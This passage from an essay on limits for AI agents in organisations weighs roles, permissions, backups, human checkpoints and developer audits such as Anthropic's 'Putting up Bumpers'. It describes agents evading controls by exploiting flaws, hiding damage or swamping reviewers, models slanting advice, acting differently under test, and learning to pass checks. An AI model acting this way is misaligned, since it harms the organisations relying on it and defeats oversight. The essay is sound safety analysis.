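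Organisations are most exposed when checking the work takes nearly as much skill as doing it, and when mistakes are slow to appear. BNY's staff can compare a country code with a map, and a wrong price on a web page will probably bring complaints within hours. But a company that rejects a good job applicant on an agent's advice may never learn of the mistake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that checking some tasks becomes too expensive even though it is technically possible. More capable models may make checking harder. Bengio and colleagues expect them to become better at producing "false but compelling output", while reviewers may not become better at judging it.

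One slanted memo is an ordinary business risk, which companies also face with human consultants. The risk is larger when thousands of companies take advice from the same model. If it slightly favoured one supplier, or its own developer's products, each company would see only a close decision. A researcher who gave the model many matched comparisons, with the suppliers' names swapped, would be much more likely to find the pattern.

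### How the limits change as models improve

| Limit | What still holds against a more capable agent | What weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow roles | An agent without a tool or a piece of data can't use it directly | The agent may influence others through the work it hands on, and the organisation gives up more by keeping an able agent in a small job |
| Limited permissions | Another system, such as a bank, can reject a request whatever the agent intends | The agent may find a software flaw or a setting that someone got wrong |
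| Reversible actions | A backup that the agent can't reach is as useful as before | The agent may do damage that stays hidden until the backups expire, or send out data that nobody can recall |
| Human checkpoints | A person can still compare a claim with a record that the agent can't change | The agent may produce too much work, or work too difficult, for the person to judge |

Human checkpoints seem likely to weaken first, because they depend on a person understanding the work, and people's understanding improves slowly if at all. Permissions should hold longer, especially where the organisation has removed a connection rather than installed software to guard it. Backups also hold up well, since restoring a file doesn't require anyone to outthink the agent that deleted it.

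An organisation also has to retest its limits when it changes models. If a company had tried and failed to break into its own network with GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute's results suggest that it would have learned little about how well the network would hold against GPT-6 Astra. Many companies receive new models through automatic updates, so this testing should be part of deciding whether to accept an update.

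### What still depends on alignment

Even with good limits, an organisation needs a model that works honestly where nobody can check the result, though not one that it could trust with unlimited power. The model should also stop when it finds a gap that its developers left by mistake, and report its own errors while there is still time to undo them. Models that plan work or review other agents need to be trustworthy too, because a reviewer that favoured the agent would approve actions that the limits are meant to stop.

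A company can gather some evidence about this itself, for example by having an expert redo a random 2% of an agent's analyses without seeing the agent's answers, then checking whether the agent's errors lean in one direction. This would work well for habits that show up in everyday tasks, but it is poor evidence about rare situations or about a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Bengio and colleagues consider such behavior a real possibility for advanced systems.

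Much of the evidence therefore has to come from developers. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, argues for relying on many imperfect checks, like the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using methods such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. *Putting up Bumpers* argues that although no single check is reliable enough, half a dozen good ones could catch dangerous misalignment in a system about as capable as a human expert.

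As with AI reviewers, the argument depends on the checks not sharing blind spots. If six independent checks each missed 30% of misaligned models, only 0.07% (0.3⁶) would pass all six. But if 5% of misaligned models could exploit a blind spot common to all six checks, at least 5% would pass.

Checks also become less reliable each time developers retrain a model that failed them, because the new model may have learned to pass rather than become aligned. Anthropic thinks a full set of excellent checks might withstand thousands of rounds of retraining, while a set of two or three could fail after a handful. It distinguishes this approach, in which developers relax or strengthen safeguards according to what the checks find, from building safeguards that would work even with a thoroughly misaligned model. A company using the model can combine the two by using the developer's findings to decide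 which tasks to delegate and keeping its own limits in case those findings are wrong.

The case for these checks is probably weaker now than when Anthropic made it in its essay. Anthropic counted on visible reasoning to make several of them more effective, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. The summer's incidents also happened during testing, when developers hoped to find problems safely, and they harmed outsiders before anyone intervened.

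Anthropic expects the approach to start failing for systems that reason much better than people, because they may get past the checks in ways no human tester would think of. It hopes that earlier, human-level systems will have helped researchers develop better methods by then. Without those methods, an organisation could still deny a more capable system access to its accounts and records, but would have little basis for trusting the system's advice.
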